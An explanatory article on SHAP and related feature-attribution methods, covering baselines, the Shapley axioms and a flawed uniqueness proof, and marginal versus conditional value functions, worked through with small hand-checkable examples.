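# SHAP and other feature-attribution methods: assumptions, differences and the semantic-match test

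## Feature attribution and two worked examples

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a number for how much it contributed. These parts, called features, can be blood-pressure values in a medical record, pixels in an image or words in a sentence. SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) is one of the most widely used feature-attribution methods. People often apply two others, LIME and integrated gradients, to the same models.

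People want such methods because some models are too complicated to read. A person can follow a small decision tree from its root to its answer, but not a large neural network. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call such a network a black box and call a method that explains it after training post-hoc. An explanation is local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it describes the model's behaviour in general. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients are all post-hoc and local. The distinction between local and global matters in practice because a feature that is very important across a whole dataset may have little importance for a particular input, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*.

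Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give an example from the Titanic passenger list. A passenger's prior chance of survival was 32%, and their model, a simple probabilistic classifier, put one passenger's chance at 67%. The explanation assigns a number to each of three features of that passenger. The number is large and positive for being female, negative for travelling third class, and slightly negative for being an adult.

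The three numbers are useful largely because a user can check whether they make sense. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the outcome. A model that relied on the ID would look accurate in testing and fail in use, but a user could spot the fault from a list of attributions with "patient ID" near the top.

### Baselines and completeness

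Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the task formally. Let F be a trained model with a numerical output, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input whose prediction needs explaining, and x′ a second input, the baseline. An attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to x′. Attribution does not change the model. If the model chooses among several classes, the user picks one and explains its score. For the Titanic passenger, one could also have explained the model's predicted 33% chance of death.

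A feature's contribution is always measured by comparison with a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues note that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. Most models cannot run with an entry missing, so the absent feature needs a substitute value. For images, the baseline is often a black picture. Other common choices, according to Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, are all zeros, the population average, inputs drawn from the training data, or a blurred copy of the image.

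The choice of baseline determines which question an attribution answers. For an applicant whom a bank's model has turned down for a loan, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests a baseline that keeps the applicant's age and differs only in things the applicant could change, such as finishing high school. Age then gets no attribution, because it is the same in both inputs. It might well get some if the baseline were an average applicant. Both explanations would be correct descriptions of the same model and decision.

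SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give additive attributions, which means that the explanation is a sum with one term per feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write such an explanation in the form

e(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and φ₀ is the starting value with every feature absent.

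Completeness is a stricter property that requires the attributions to sum exactly to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, F(x) − F(x′). If the baseline is a set of inputs, the average prediction over the set replaces F(x′). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and game theorists call it efficiency. SHAP and integrated gradients have it. LIME's explanations have the additive form but need not sum exactly to the prediction.

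Attribution is easy for a linear model with a single baseline. Let F = 3x₁ + 2x₂, with baseline (1, 1) and input (2, 4). The prediction is 14 and the baseline prediction is 5. Moving x₁ from 1 to 2 adds 3 and moving x₂ from 1 to 4 adds 6, in either order, which accounts for the full difference of 9. Attribution is harder when features interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another. Completeness still requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the two predictions, but it doesn't determine how to divide that difference among the features. A rule that assigned all of it to the first feature in the list would satisfy completeness.

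### The model and the world behind the data

An attribution describes what a model did with an input. Reading it as a statement about the patients or borrowers in the data can lead to serious errors. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, waist circumference and systolic blood pressure, using a US health survey of 25,535 people. In that model, higher blood pressure lowers the predicted risk of death. The attributions correctly reflect this, but they are not evidence that raising a patient's blood pressure would help.

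Sarpong and Commey draw the same distinction in causal terms. A feature's causal effect is what would happen if someone changed that feature in the world. Most attribution methods compute something weaker, an association relative to a chosen reference. That association is a causal effect only under assumptions about how the data were generated, which users rarely state and the data satisfy even less often.

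Chen and colleagues argue that a different kind of attribution is appropriate when the user wants to learn about the world rather than the model. They ran one experiment for each purpose. In the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and reset them to their averages one after another, up to ten features. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from attributions that credit only the features the model uses than when it came from attributions that spread credit over correlated features. This result is close to guaranteed, since resetting a feature the model ignores cannot change its output, but lowering the predicted risk is also what a refused borrower would care about.

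The gene example gave the opposite result. Chen and colleagues took expression measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and ignore the rest. A ranking that spread credit over correlated genes recovered more of the 40 than a ranking that credited only the genes in the model. But the advantage depends partly on the choice of model. With a different linear model, which itself spreads weight over correlated genes, even the model-only attributions reflected the correlations better.

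### Three families of methods

Coalition methods such as SHAP treat some features as present and the rest as absent, and average how much the output changes when a given feature is added. Local surrogate methods such as LIME vary the input, record the model's output for each variation, and fit a simple model to the results near the original input. The simple model's coefficients serve as the attributions. Gradient methods start from the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and integrated gradients adds up these slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

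LIME and the general form of SHAP are model-agnostic, meaning they work for any type of model, because they only need to run the model on inputs they choose. Integrated gradients needs slopes, so it does not work for ensembles of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. The families also differ in their assumptions. A coalition method needs a rule for absent features, a surrogate method needs a definition of "near", and integrated gradients needs a baseline and a path. Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

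These assumptions affect faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local faithfulness, meaning that LIME's simple model should behave like the original near the input, even if it approximates the original poorly elsewhere.

### From Shapley's games to SHAP

The mathematics behind SHAP comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley set out the idea in a RAND Corporation memorandum in 1951 and then in *A value for n-person games* (1953, reissued 2009). He wanted to determine how much taking part in a game is worth to a player before it is played, and he showed that only one value satisfies three simple axioms. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". It became a central concept of cooperative game theory, with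 applications in economics and politics (Hart, *Shapley Value*, 2008).

To apply the Shapley value to a model, one treats the features as players and the prediction as what they jointly produce. Sundararajan and Najmi recount that statisticians had already used the value to divide a regression's goodness of fit among its variables, though goodness of fit describes a whole dataset rather than a single prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko mention two early uses in machine learning. In 2004 Keinan and colleagues used the Shapley value to work out which parts of a biological or artificial network perform which function, and in 2007 Cohen and colleagues adapted that work to select features for a model.

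Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied Shapley values to single predictions seven years before SHAP. To show why coalitions of features matter, they used the expression 1 OR 1, which equals 1. Hiding either input alone leaves the result at 1, so a method that hides one feature at a time wrongly gives both inputs zero importance. With both inputs hidden, the result is 1 in three of the four possible cases, an average of ¾, and learning either input raises it to 1. Their method gives ⅛ to each input, and these sum to the difference between 1 and ¾, as completeness requires. Because the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, they estimated the values by sampling.

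Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, built on this line of work and called their numbers "expectation Shapley values". They introduced the name SHAP in their 2017 paper, which brought six existing methods under the additive formula: LIME, two methods for neural networks (DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation), and three earlier applications of Shapley values. The common framework was new, although researchers had already used Shapley values to explain predictions. They also argued that only Shapley values satisfy three desirable properties together, including completeness, and offered faster ways to estimate them. Sundararajan and Najmi later objected that the uniqueness result settles less than it seems to, because one can turn a model into a game in several ways, and each way gives its own Shapley values for the same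 prediction.

### Examples A and B

Two small functions show the differences between methods more clearly than a trained network would, because a reader can check every number by hand.

Example A is g(u, s) = 2us − u, where u is a number that averages 0 and s is a switch that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of u. The output is u when s = 1 and −u when s = 0. The input to explain is u = −1, s = 0, which gives an output of 1. The average output is 0, so if a method satisfies completeness and uses the average as its baseline, its attributions to u and s must sum to 1.

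The output is 1 when u is negative and the switch is off. Turning the switch on or changing u to +1 lowers the output to −1, but doing both returns it to 1, so neither feature alone explains the output. In *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) used a version of this function with a third feature added to generate synthetic data. They used it to test semantic match, their procedure for checking a stated hypothesis about a model against its attributions.

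Example B is the function h(a, b) = a·b², evaluated at a = 1 and b = 2 with baseline (0, 0). The output is 4 and the baseline output is 0, so the difference to divide between the two features is 4. Setting either feature to 0 reduces the output to 0, which might suggest equal shares. But doubling a doubles the output, while doubling b quadruples it, so one could reasonably give b a larger share.

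The examples require different things of a method. Example A has a distribution of inputs, and its switch is always 0 or 1. Example B has a single baseline and is smooth everywhere, so gradient methods apply to it without difficulty.

Sundararajan and colleagues work through a similar case, min(x₁, x₂) (the smaller of two numbers), where the input is (1, 3), the baseline is (0, 0) and the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all of the output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley's approach averages over the orders in which the two features can change, and gives ½ to each. Both splits satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either one, although they devised integrated gradients. Even if the two methods agreed, that would not establish that either is faithful to the model,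 as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out. Example A, which splits 1, and Example B, which splits 4, raise the same question of what each split means when several methods divide one output differently.

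## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP uses the Shapley value to divide a prediction among features. The calculation requires only the model's output for every coalition, which is a subset of features treated as present while the rest are treated as absent. The value function, v, gives these outputs. If N is the set of all n features, v(N) is the prediction, and v(∅), with every feature absent, is the baseline prediction.

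### An average over orders

The calculation starts with every feature absent and adds the features one at a time, crediting each change in the output to the feature just added. This credit usually depends on which features were already present, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all n! possible orders.

Aaron Fisher illustrates this in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* with invented numbers for COVID-19 screening. An analyst estimates the chance that a health-care worker is infected from three facts: no dry cough, a fever and a positive nasal swab. With none of these facts, the estimate is 0.10. With one fact, it is 0.05 (no cough), 0.20 (fever) or 0.96 (positive swab). With two, it is 0.15 (fever and no cough), 0.93 (positive swab and no cough) or 0.99 (fever and positive swab). With all three, it is 0.98. Each row below shows how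 the estimate changes as the analyst learns the facts in one particular order.

| Order | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| cough, fever, swab | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| cough, swab, fever | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| fever, cough, swab | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| fever, swab, cough | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| swab, cough, fever | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| swab, fever, cough | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
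| **Average** | −0.033 | 0.072 | 0.842 |

The fever adds 0.10 when it comes first but only 0.03 right after the swab, because by then the estimate is already close to 1. Every row sums to 0.88, the difference between 0.98 and 0.10, so the averages do too, apart from rounding.

Some orders repeat the same calculation. The credit for feature i depends on which features came before it, but not on how those features were arranged among themselves. Of the n! orders, exactly |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! have the members of a coalition S before i and all other features after it, where |S| is the number of features in S. Grouping the orders in this way gives the usual form of the Shapley value:

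φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. With three features, the weight is ⅓ for the empty coalition, ⅙ for each coalition of one and ⅓ for the coalition of both other features. For the fever this gives ⅓ × 0.10 + ⅙ × 0.10 + ⅙ × 0.03 + ⅓ × 0.05, which is 0.072 again.

### The coalition values of Examples A and B

Example B is h(a, b) = a·b² at a = 1 and b = 2, with baseline (0, 0). An absent feature takes the value 0, so the output is 0 unless both features are present.

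In Example A, the prediction to explain is the output of g(u, s) = 2us − u at u = −1 and s = 0. The baseline is a dataset in which u averages 0 and s is 0 or 1 equally often, and v is the average output over the absent features' values in that dataset. With only u present, the output is 1 when s = 0 and −1 when s = 1, which averages 0. With only s present, the output is −u, which also averages 0. The marginal and conditional value functions agree here because u and s are independent.

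| Features present | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| u only / a only | 0 | 0 |
| s only / b only | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 4 |

In both examples, whichever feature comes second gets all the credit. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so the SHAP values are ½ and ½ in Example A, and 2 and 2 in Example B.

The split in Example B is equal even though only b is squared, because the Shapley formula uses only the four outputs in the table. The functions a·b² and 4ab/2 give the same four outputs for this input and baseline, so they get the same SHAP values.

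### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee justify the equal average over orders by three properties that they think an additive explanation should have.

Local accuracy, another name for completeness, requires φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ = F(x), where F(x) is the prediction and φ₀ = v(∅).

Missingness requires φᵢ = 0 if feature i is missing from the original input, for example because a measurement failed. No features are missing in Examples A and B, so this property has no effect there.

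Consistency compares two models. Let v and w be their value functions. If

w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

for every coalition S without i, then the attribution of i under w must be at least as large as under v. In other words, if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every situation, the feature's attribution should not go down.

They proved that, for a given value function, only one additive explanation has all three properties, and its attributions are the Shapley values. They concluded that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

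As stated, the theorem is false. In Example B, if a is always added before b, a gets 0 and b gets 4. These attributions sum to 4, as local accuracy requires, and missingness holds trivially. Consistency holds because the attribution of b is a single difference, v({a, b}) − v({a}). If b adds at least as much to every coalition in another model, it adds at least as much to {a}, so its attribution cannot fall. The same reasoning works for a. The split (0, 4) therefore has all three properties, although the Shapley values are (2, 2).

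Fisher proves this for any number of features. He also shows that one can average the orders using any nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In Example B, that allows any split of the 4 between a and b in which neither gets a negative amount.

### Symmetry and the published correction

The missing condition is symmetry, which requires φᵢ = φⱼ if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j. In Example B, a and b meet this condition, so symmetry and local accuracy together force the split (2, 2).

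Game theorists had already included symmetry. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) lists the standard axioms behind Shapley's result as efficiency, symmetry, linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of each game's attributions) and the null-player axiom (a player who never changes the outcome gets nothing). Young found in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985) that a single monotonicity axiom could replace linearity and the null-player axiom if efficiency and symmetry were kept. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) gave a new proof of his result. SHAP's local accuracy corresponds to Young's efficiency, and its consistency to his monotonicity.

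Lundberg and Lee listed symmetry among their assumptions in their 2016 paper. In 2017 they dropped it as redundant and offered a short proof that consistency implies it.

That proof contains an error. At one step, Lundberg and Lee swap two features and assume the result is unchanged, but this only follows if symmetry already holds. Van Batenburg (2025) explains the error in detail in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, and Fisher traces it to the same step. Van Batenburg's counterexample is a game with two features in which either feature alone gives 1 and both together give 3. Adding the features in one fixed order gives one feature 2 and the other 1, although they are interchangeable and their Shapley values are 1½ each. Readers can check this by hand, so they don't have to rely on the authority of a bachelor's thesis.

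Van Batenburg also found that restoring symmetry is not quite enough. Suppose one of two interchangeable features is missing from the input. Its attribution must be 0 by missingness, and the other feature's must then be 0 by symmetry, so the attributions no longer sum to the prediction. His corrected theorem therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to features present in the input. With that change, he derives uniqueness from Young's theorem.

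The formula printed in the 2017 theorem has a separate error in its weights. In one of van Batenburg's examples, the printed version gives two features ½ each, but their values should sum to 2. Fisher, who discussed his comment with Lundberg, says the errata document for the 2017 paper lists a typo in this formula. Lee (2022), in slides for a university course, lists symmetry among the axioms that make the Shapley value unique.

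This doesn't change correctly computed SHAP values, because SHAP weights all feature orders equally and so satisfies symmetry anyway. But the conclusion about competing methods no longer holds, because a method can satisfy local accuracy and consistency without giving Shapley values. Justifying equal weights requires a separate argument for symmetry.

Fisher doubts that the argument is as good for predictions as for games. In a game, one can subtract the cost of recruiting a player from what the team earns, after which the order of recruitment hardly matters. A medical test's cost is in dollars and the prediction is a probability, so one cannot subtract the cost from the prediction. Doctors also tend to do cheap tests first. A physical examination for a broken arm nearly always comes before the X-ray, when it can still change the doctor's mind, yet SHAP gives half the weight to the order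 in which the X-ray has already shown whether the arm is broken. In the COVID-19 example, counting only the orders in which the swab comes last raises the credit for the fever from 0.072 to 0.10.

*Asymmetric Shapley Values* (Frye et al., 2020) drops symmetry so that the weights can reflect known causal structure in the data. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. A model that receives a complete medical record gets it in no meaningful order, and Fisher considers equal weights a reasonable default for debugging such a model. Equal weights are harder to defend for explaining how a diagnosis developed over several visits.

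### Unique only for a fixed value function

Even the corrected theorem takes the value function v as given. It determines how to divide the difference between v(N) and v(∅), but not what the model's output should be when a feature is absent. Sundararajan and Najmi's objection that one can turn a model into a game in several ways therefore applies equally to the corrected theorem. According to Sarpong and Commey, the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

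In Example B, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the SHAP values from 2 each to 0 for a and 4 for b. The baseline output is still 0, so there is still a difference of 4 to divide. But a now has the same value in the input and the baseline, so adding it never changes the output. Each split is unique for its own value function.

Pliatsika's *We need to explain our explanations* describes a student who received a B+. Comparing the student with classmates who failed rather than with classmates who got an A+ can reverse the signs of the attributions. By local accuracy, the totals of the two sets of attributions differ by exactly the difference between the average predictions for the two comparison groups.

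The game also depends on the choice of features and output. Someone could treat systolic and diastolic blood pressure as one feature because treatment usually affects both, or explain whether the student gets exactly an A− instead of explaining the grade itself. Pliatsika concludes that people who publish SHAP values should state these choices alongside them.

The uniqueness theorem cannot show that a SHAP value is the only reasonable attribution for a given model and input, though people are sometimes tempted to read it that way. But once a user has chosen a value function and accepts symmetry, the theorem rules out every other division, so Sundararajan and Najmi seem to go too far in calling the result meaningless.

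### The 2017 user studies

Lundberg and Lee also argued for SHAP on the grounds that it agrees with human judgment. They asked participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to divide the output of a simple model among its inputs. They then compared the answers with the attributions from SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT.

In the sickness task, which 30 people completed, a patient's score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Participants divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. If the fever is added first, it raises the score by 5 and the cough then lowers it by 3. Adding the cough first swaps these contributions, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average of 5 and −3, which is 1.

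In the profit task, which 52 people completed, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. Together they earned $1 for each question the best man answered correctly, or $5 in total. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The best two men split the first $4 equally because either could have earned it alone, and the best man gets the last dollar.

Lundberg and Lee report much stronger agreement with people for SHAP than for the other methods. Their evidence is the most common answer in each task, which can come from well under half of the participants.

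The profit task is also more informative than the sickness task. In the sickness task the symptoms are interchangeable, so anyone who treats them alike and makes the shares add up to 2 will answer 1 and 1. Agreement with SHAP there favours it over methods that break one of those two rules, but not over an even split. The profit task can distinguish SHAP from an even split, which would give each man $1.67.

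A reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's paper objected that they had chosen these cases to favour SHAP, and described one where SHAP might not match intuition. A unit in an image-recognition network outputs a positive number when it detects a certain pattern and 0 otherwise. When the output is 0, a person might say that no pixel mattered, while SHAP could give positive values to the pixels that fit the pattern and negative values to the rest. A small calculation shows that this can happen. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ − ½, or 0 if that is negative, and the input is (1, −1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 0 for both input and baseline, but the SHAP values are ¼ and −¼, because x₁ on its own would have raised the output to ½. The reviewer later wrote that Lundberg and Lee had addressed the concerns, but did not say how.

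Lundberg and Lee's test assumes that a good explanation should match one given by people who understand the model. Their participants did understand it, since they knew the whole rule and it was obvious what an absent symptom meant. The studies are therefore some evidence that people find Shapley's division fair when they know all the coalition values. But people who use SHAP on a large model want an explanation because they don't know the rule. Agreement on two small puzzles cannot show that these users will interpret the numbers correctly, or that the value function suits their question.

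### Reading a SHAP value

A SHAP value differs from a slope, the rate at which the output changes with the feature, though the two are easily confused. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight in the model and mᵢ its average in the baseline data. Even a feature with a very large weight therefore gets 0 when it is at its average. Suppose a model adds 3 to a risk score for smokers, and half of the people in the data smoke. Smoking status then gets 1.5 for a smoker and −1.5 for a non-smoker, although its weight is 3. The SHAP value and the slope can also have opposite signs. In Example A, raising u slightly from −1 lowers the output, so the slope is negative, but the SHAP value of u is +½.

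A SHAP value is also different from the effect of deleting the feature. Deletion compares the full input with the input minus one feature, which is only one term in the Shapley formula, with a weight of 1/n. In the sickness task, each symptom has a SHAP value of +1, yet removing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5. Someone who inferred from the +1 that removing the fever would lower the score would get the direction wrong. In the profit task, removing the best man costs the group $1 and removing either of the others costs nothing, but the SHAP values are $3, $2 and $0. Retraining the model without a feature measures a third effect, because the new model can make more use of the remaining features.

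The gap between SHAP values and deletion effects comes from interactions. For two features i and j, the interaction is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the effect of each one alone:

v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

In the sickness task, the interaction is 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. The Shapley value gives half of it to each symptom, so each gets 5 − 4 = 1. With more features, each interaction is split equally among the features involved.

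In Examples A and B, neither feature has any effect alone, so the SHAP values consist entirely of halved interactions. This can't be determined from the values alone. The function ½ − u/2 − s has no interaction, but for the same input and baseline data as Example A, it also outputs 1 and has SHAP values of ½ and ½. Turning the switch on lowers this function's output from 1 to 0, compared with 1 to −1 in Example A.

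## What SHAP assumes when a feature is absent

The Shapley formula needs an output for every coalition, but most models cannot run on an input with missing entries. Lundberg and Lee describe an earlier method, Shapley regression values, that trains a separate model for each coalition, using only the features in it. With 20 features, this would take about a million models, and the attributions would describe all of them rather than the one in use. SHAP instead keeps the original model and fills in values for the absent features.

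### Three value functions

Let S be the coalition of present features, R the remaining, absent features, and x the input to explain. Let X be a row drawn at random from a dataset, and let E stand for the average over such draws. The three common value functions are:

- single-baseline: v(S) = F(x_S, x′_R)
- marginal: v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_R)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

One version takes the values of the absent features from a single chosen input, x′. The marginal version takes them from every row of the baseline data in turn and averages the outputs. The conditional version also averages, but only over rows in which the present features have the same values as in x. Suppose a patient is two metres tall and weight is absent. The marginal version uses the weights of everyone in the data, including people who weigh 45 kilograms, while the conditional version uses only the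 weights of people who are two metres tall.

Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". Sundararajan and Najmi call the marginal version "random baseline" Shapley, a helpful name because marginal SHAP values are single-baseline SHAP values averaged over many baselines.

The marginal version breaks the link between present and absent features, but it keeps the links among the absent ones, since their values all come from the same row. Some variants draw each absent feature from a different row, which breaks those links too. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this changes the result. Suppose a model multiplies two features that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Its average output is ½ over whole rows, but ¼ when the two values are drawn separately. For the input (1, 1), whose output is 1, the attributions must sum to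 ½ with whole rows and ¾ with separate draws.

### From the 2017 definition to the software

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function. Because it is hard to compute, they offered two optional simplifications:

E[F(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S] ≈ E[F(x_S, X_R)] ≈ F(x_S, E[X_R]).

The first step assumes that the features are independent, so knowing the present features tells us nothing about the absent ones, and the conditional average equals the marginal average. The second step assumes that the model is linear. A linear model's average output equals its output at the average input, so we can run the model once with the absent features set to their averages instead of running it many times. This can fail for other models. For example, if a model squares a feature that is 1 or 3 equally often, its average output is 5, but its output at the feature's average value of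 2 is 4.

Common software uses the marginal version, also called the interventional version. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator from the 2017 paper, draws rows from the training data, inserts the present features' values into each row and averages the outputs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the interventional version as the common one and notes that the Python package shap implements it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) reports that recent releases also default to the marginal version for tree-based models. According to an older version of the SHAP documentation, the default for trees is the marginal version if the user supplies baseline data. Otherwise, the software uses the number of training samples that went down each branch. The current documentation lists "auto"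 as the default.

People who use SHAP without choosing a value function usually get marginal Shapley values, although the paper they cite defines conditional ones. The two are equal when features are independent but can differ greatly when they are not.

### A feature and its exact copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with the model F(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second feature. The first feature is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the second is a copy of it. For the input where both equal 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the two features' attributions must sum to ½.

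| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature present | ½ | ½ |
| Output with only the first present | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only the second present | ½ | 1 |
| Output with both present | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of the first** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **SHAP value of the second** | **0** | **0.25** |

The versions differ only when the second feature is present and the first is absent. The marginal version still fills in the first feature with 0 half of the time. In the conditional version, a second feature of 1 means that the first must also be 1, so the output is already 1. The conditional version therefore gives the whole ½ to whichever feature is added first. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25, so the second feature gets half of the credit even though the model never uses it.

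This does not contradict the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function v, not to the model F. In the conditional game, adding the second feature to the empty coalition raises v from ½ to 1, so the feature is not a null player, even though F does not depend on it. Janzing et al. and Sundararajan and Najmi both make this point.

### The causal case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is correct in principle and that the 2017 definition is the mistake. They base this on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Seeing people with umbrellas is evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas does not make it rain. Similarly, learning a feature's value changes what one should expect of related features, but setting that value does not change them.

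They then separate a person's actual features from the numbers that someone enters into the program. In the world, a patient's age affects their blood pressure. Inside the computer, one can type in a different age and leave the blood pressure as it was. The entries are the causes of the output, and the causal relations among the patient's real features don't matter for this purpose. In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causality, setting the entries in S gives an average output of

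E[F(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[F(x_S, X_R)],

which is the marginal value function. In the coin example, entering a different value for the second feature never changes the output, so it deserves no credit. On this view the software had been computing the right quantity all along under the name of an approximation. Janzing and colleagues warned others against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

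Sundararajan and Najmi found that conditional values can mislead in practice too. They trained a linear model on ten features from the records of 442 diabetes patients, and the fitted model used only three. Conditional attribution also assigned credit to the other seven.

Another of their examples shows that a feature's conditional attribution can move in the opposite direction to its effect. The model is 100x + y, and the data contain three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the conditional SHAP value of y from about 16.1 to about −7.9. In these data y is 0 only when x is 1, so y = 0 is strong evidence of a high output, and the conditional SHAP value of y includes the effect of that evidence. Anyone who read the attributions as a description of the formula would conclude that y lowers the output.

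### The case for respecting dependence

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) accept the original conditional definition and treat the independence assumption as an error to correct. They point out that features in real datasets are very rarely independent, and that explanations that assume they are may be badly wrong even for a simple linear model.

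The marginal version also runs the model on inputs that cannot occur, such as (1, 0) in the coin example, where the two features are always equal. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls such inputs "off-manifold", meaning outside the region where real data fall. Training data do not constrain the model's behaviour there, which can make marginal attributions misleading.

Aas and colleagues proposed four ways to estimate the conditional average. The first assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. The second, a Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's observed distribution and assumes a normal form only for the dependence between features. The third gives more weight to training rows whose present features are close to those of the input. The fourth combines this weighting with one of the first two, because weighting works well when few features are present but poorly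 when many are.

They tested these approaches on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true conditional values. In one simulation with ten features and a tree-based model, the average error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP and 0.199 for the best combined approach. An early version of Tree SHAP, which was supposed to account for some of the dependence, had an average error of 1.181, almost the same as Kernel SHAP.

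In experiments on linear models, Janzing and colleagues found that marginal estimates came much closer than conditional ones to the correct attribution, which they took to be each feature's weight times its distance from the average. But for a linear model that formula is the marginal SHAP value, just as the truth in the simulations of Aas and colleagues was the conditional SHAP value. Each group measured errors against the definition it preferred. The experiments show how well one can estimate each quantity and how far apart the two can be, but they are not evidence about which one a user should want.

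The gap can be large on real data. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. Kernel SHAP and the combined approach gave similar values for two features that were almost independent of the others, but very different values for two that depended strongly on others. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk the most under the combined approach lowered it the most under Kernel SHAP.

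Aas and colleagues also suggest adding up the SHAP values of strongly related features and reporting only the total. In the coin example this removes the disagreement, because the pair's total is 0.5 in both versions. It helps less when the groups remain dependent on each other, as in the mortgage data, where most group totals still differed.

### The difficulty of estimating conditional values

A conditional value function needs a separate estimate for every coalition. Ten features form 1,022 coalitions, excluding the empty and complete ones, and each has its own distribution of the absent features' values given the present ones.

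Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious method, averaging over the training rows that match the input exactly on the present features, can fail badly. Precise measurements can easily make every value in the input unique in the data. Then, as soon as any one feature is present, the only matching row is the input itself, so the estimate jumps to the full prediction. The first feature added gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same share, whatever the model does. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise made all ten attributions identical. Counting approximate matches reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be, and there is no clear rule for choosing that.

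Computing time is a further obstacle. In the gene experiment by Chen and colleagues, preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop. Fitting the alternative linear model, which spread the weight itself, took seconds and worked about as well.

Newer work tries to improve the estimates and quantify their uncertainty. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies large models pretrained on tabular data to the problem. Gnasso derived confidence intervals for a global version of conditional importance, which summarises a feature's role over a whole dataset. In a simulation with 500 observations, his 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of runs, depending on the feature. This is encouraging, but the simulated features were independent and normally distributed, which his estimator's dependence model allowed. Real data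 with complex dependence between features are a harder test. He also gives a bound on the error that a wrong dependence model can cause.

### Explaining the model or the data

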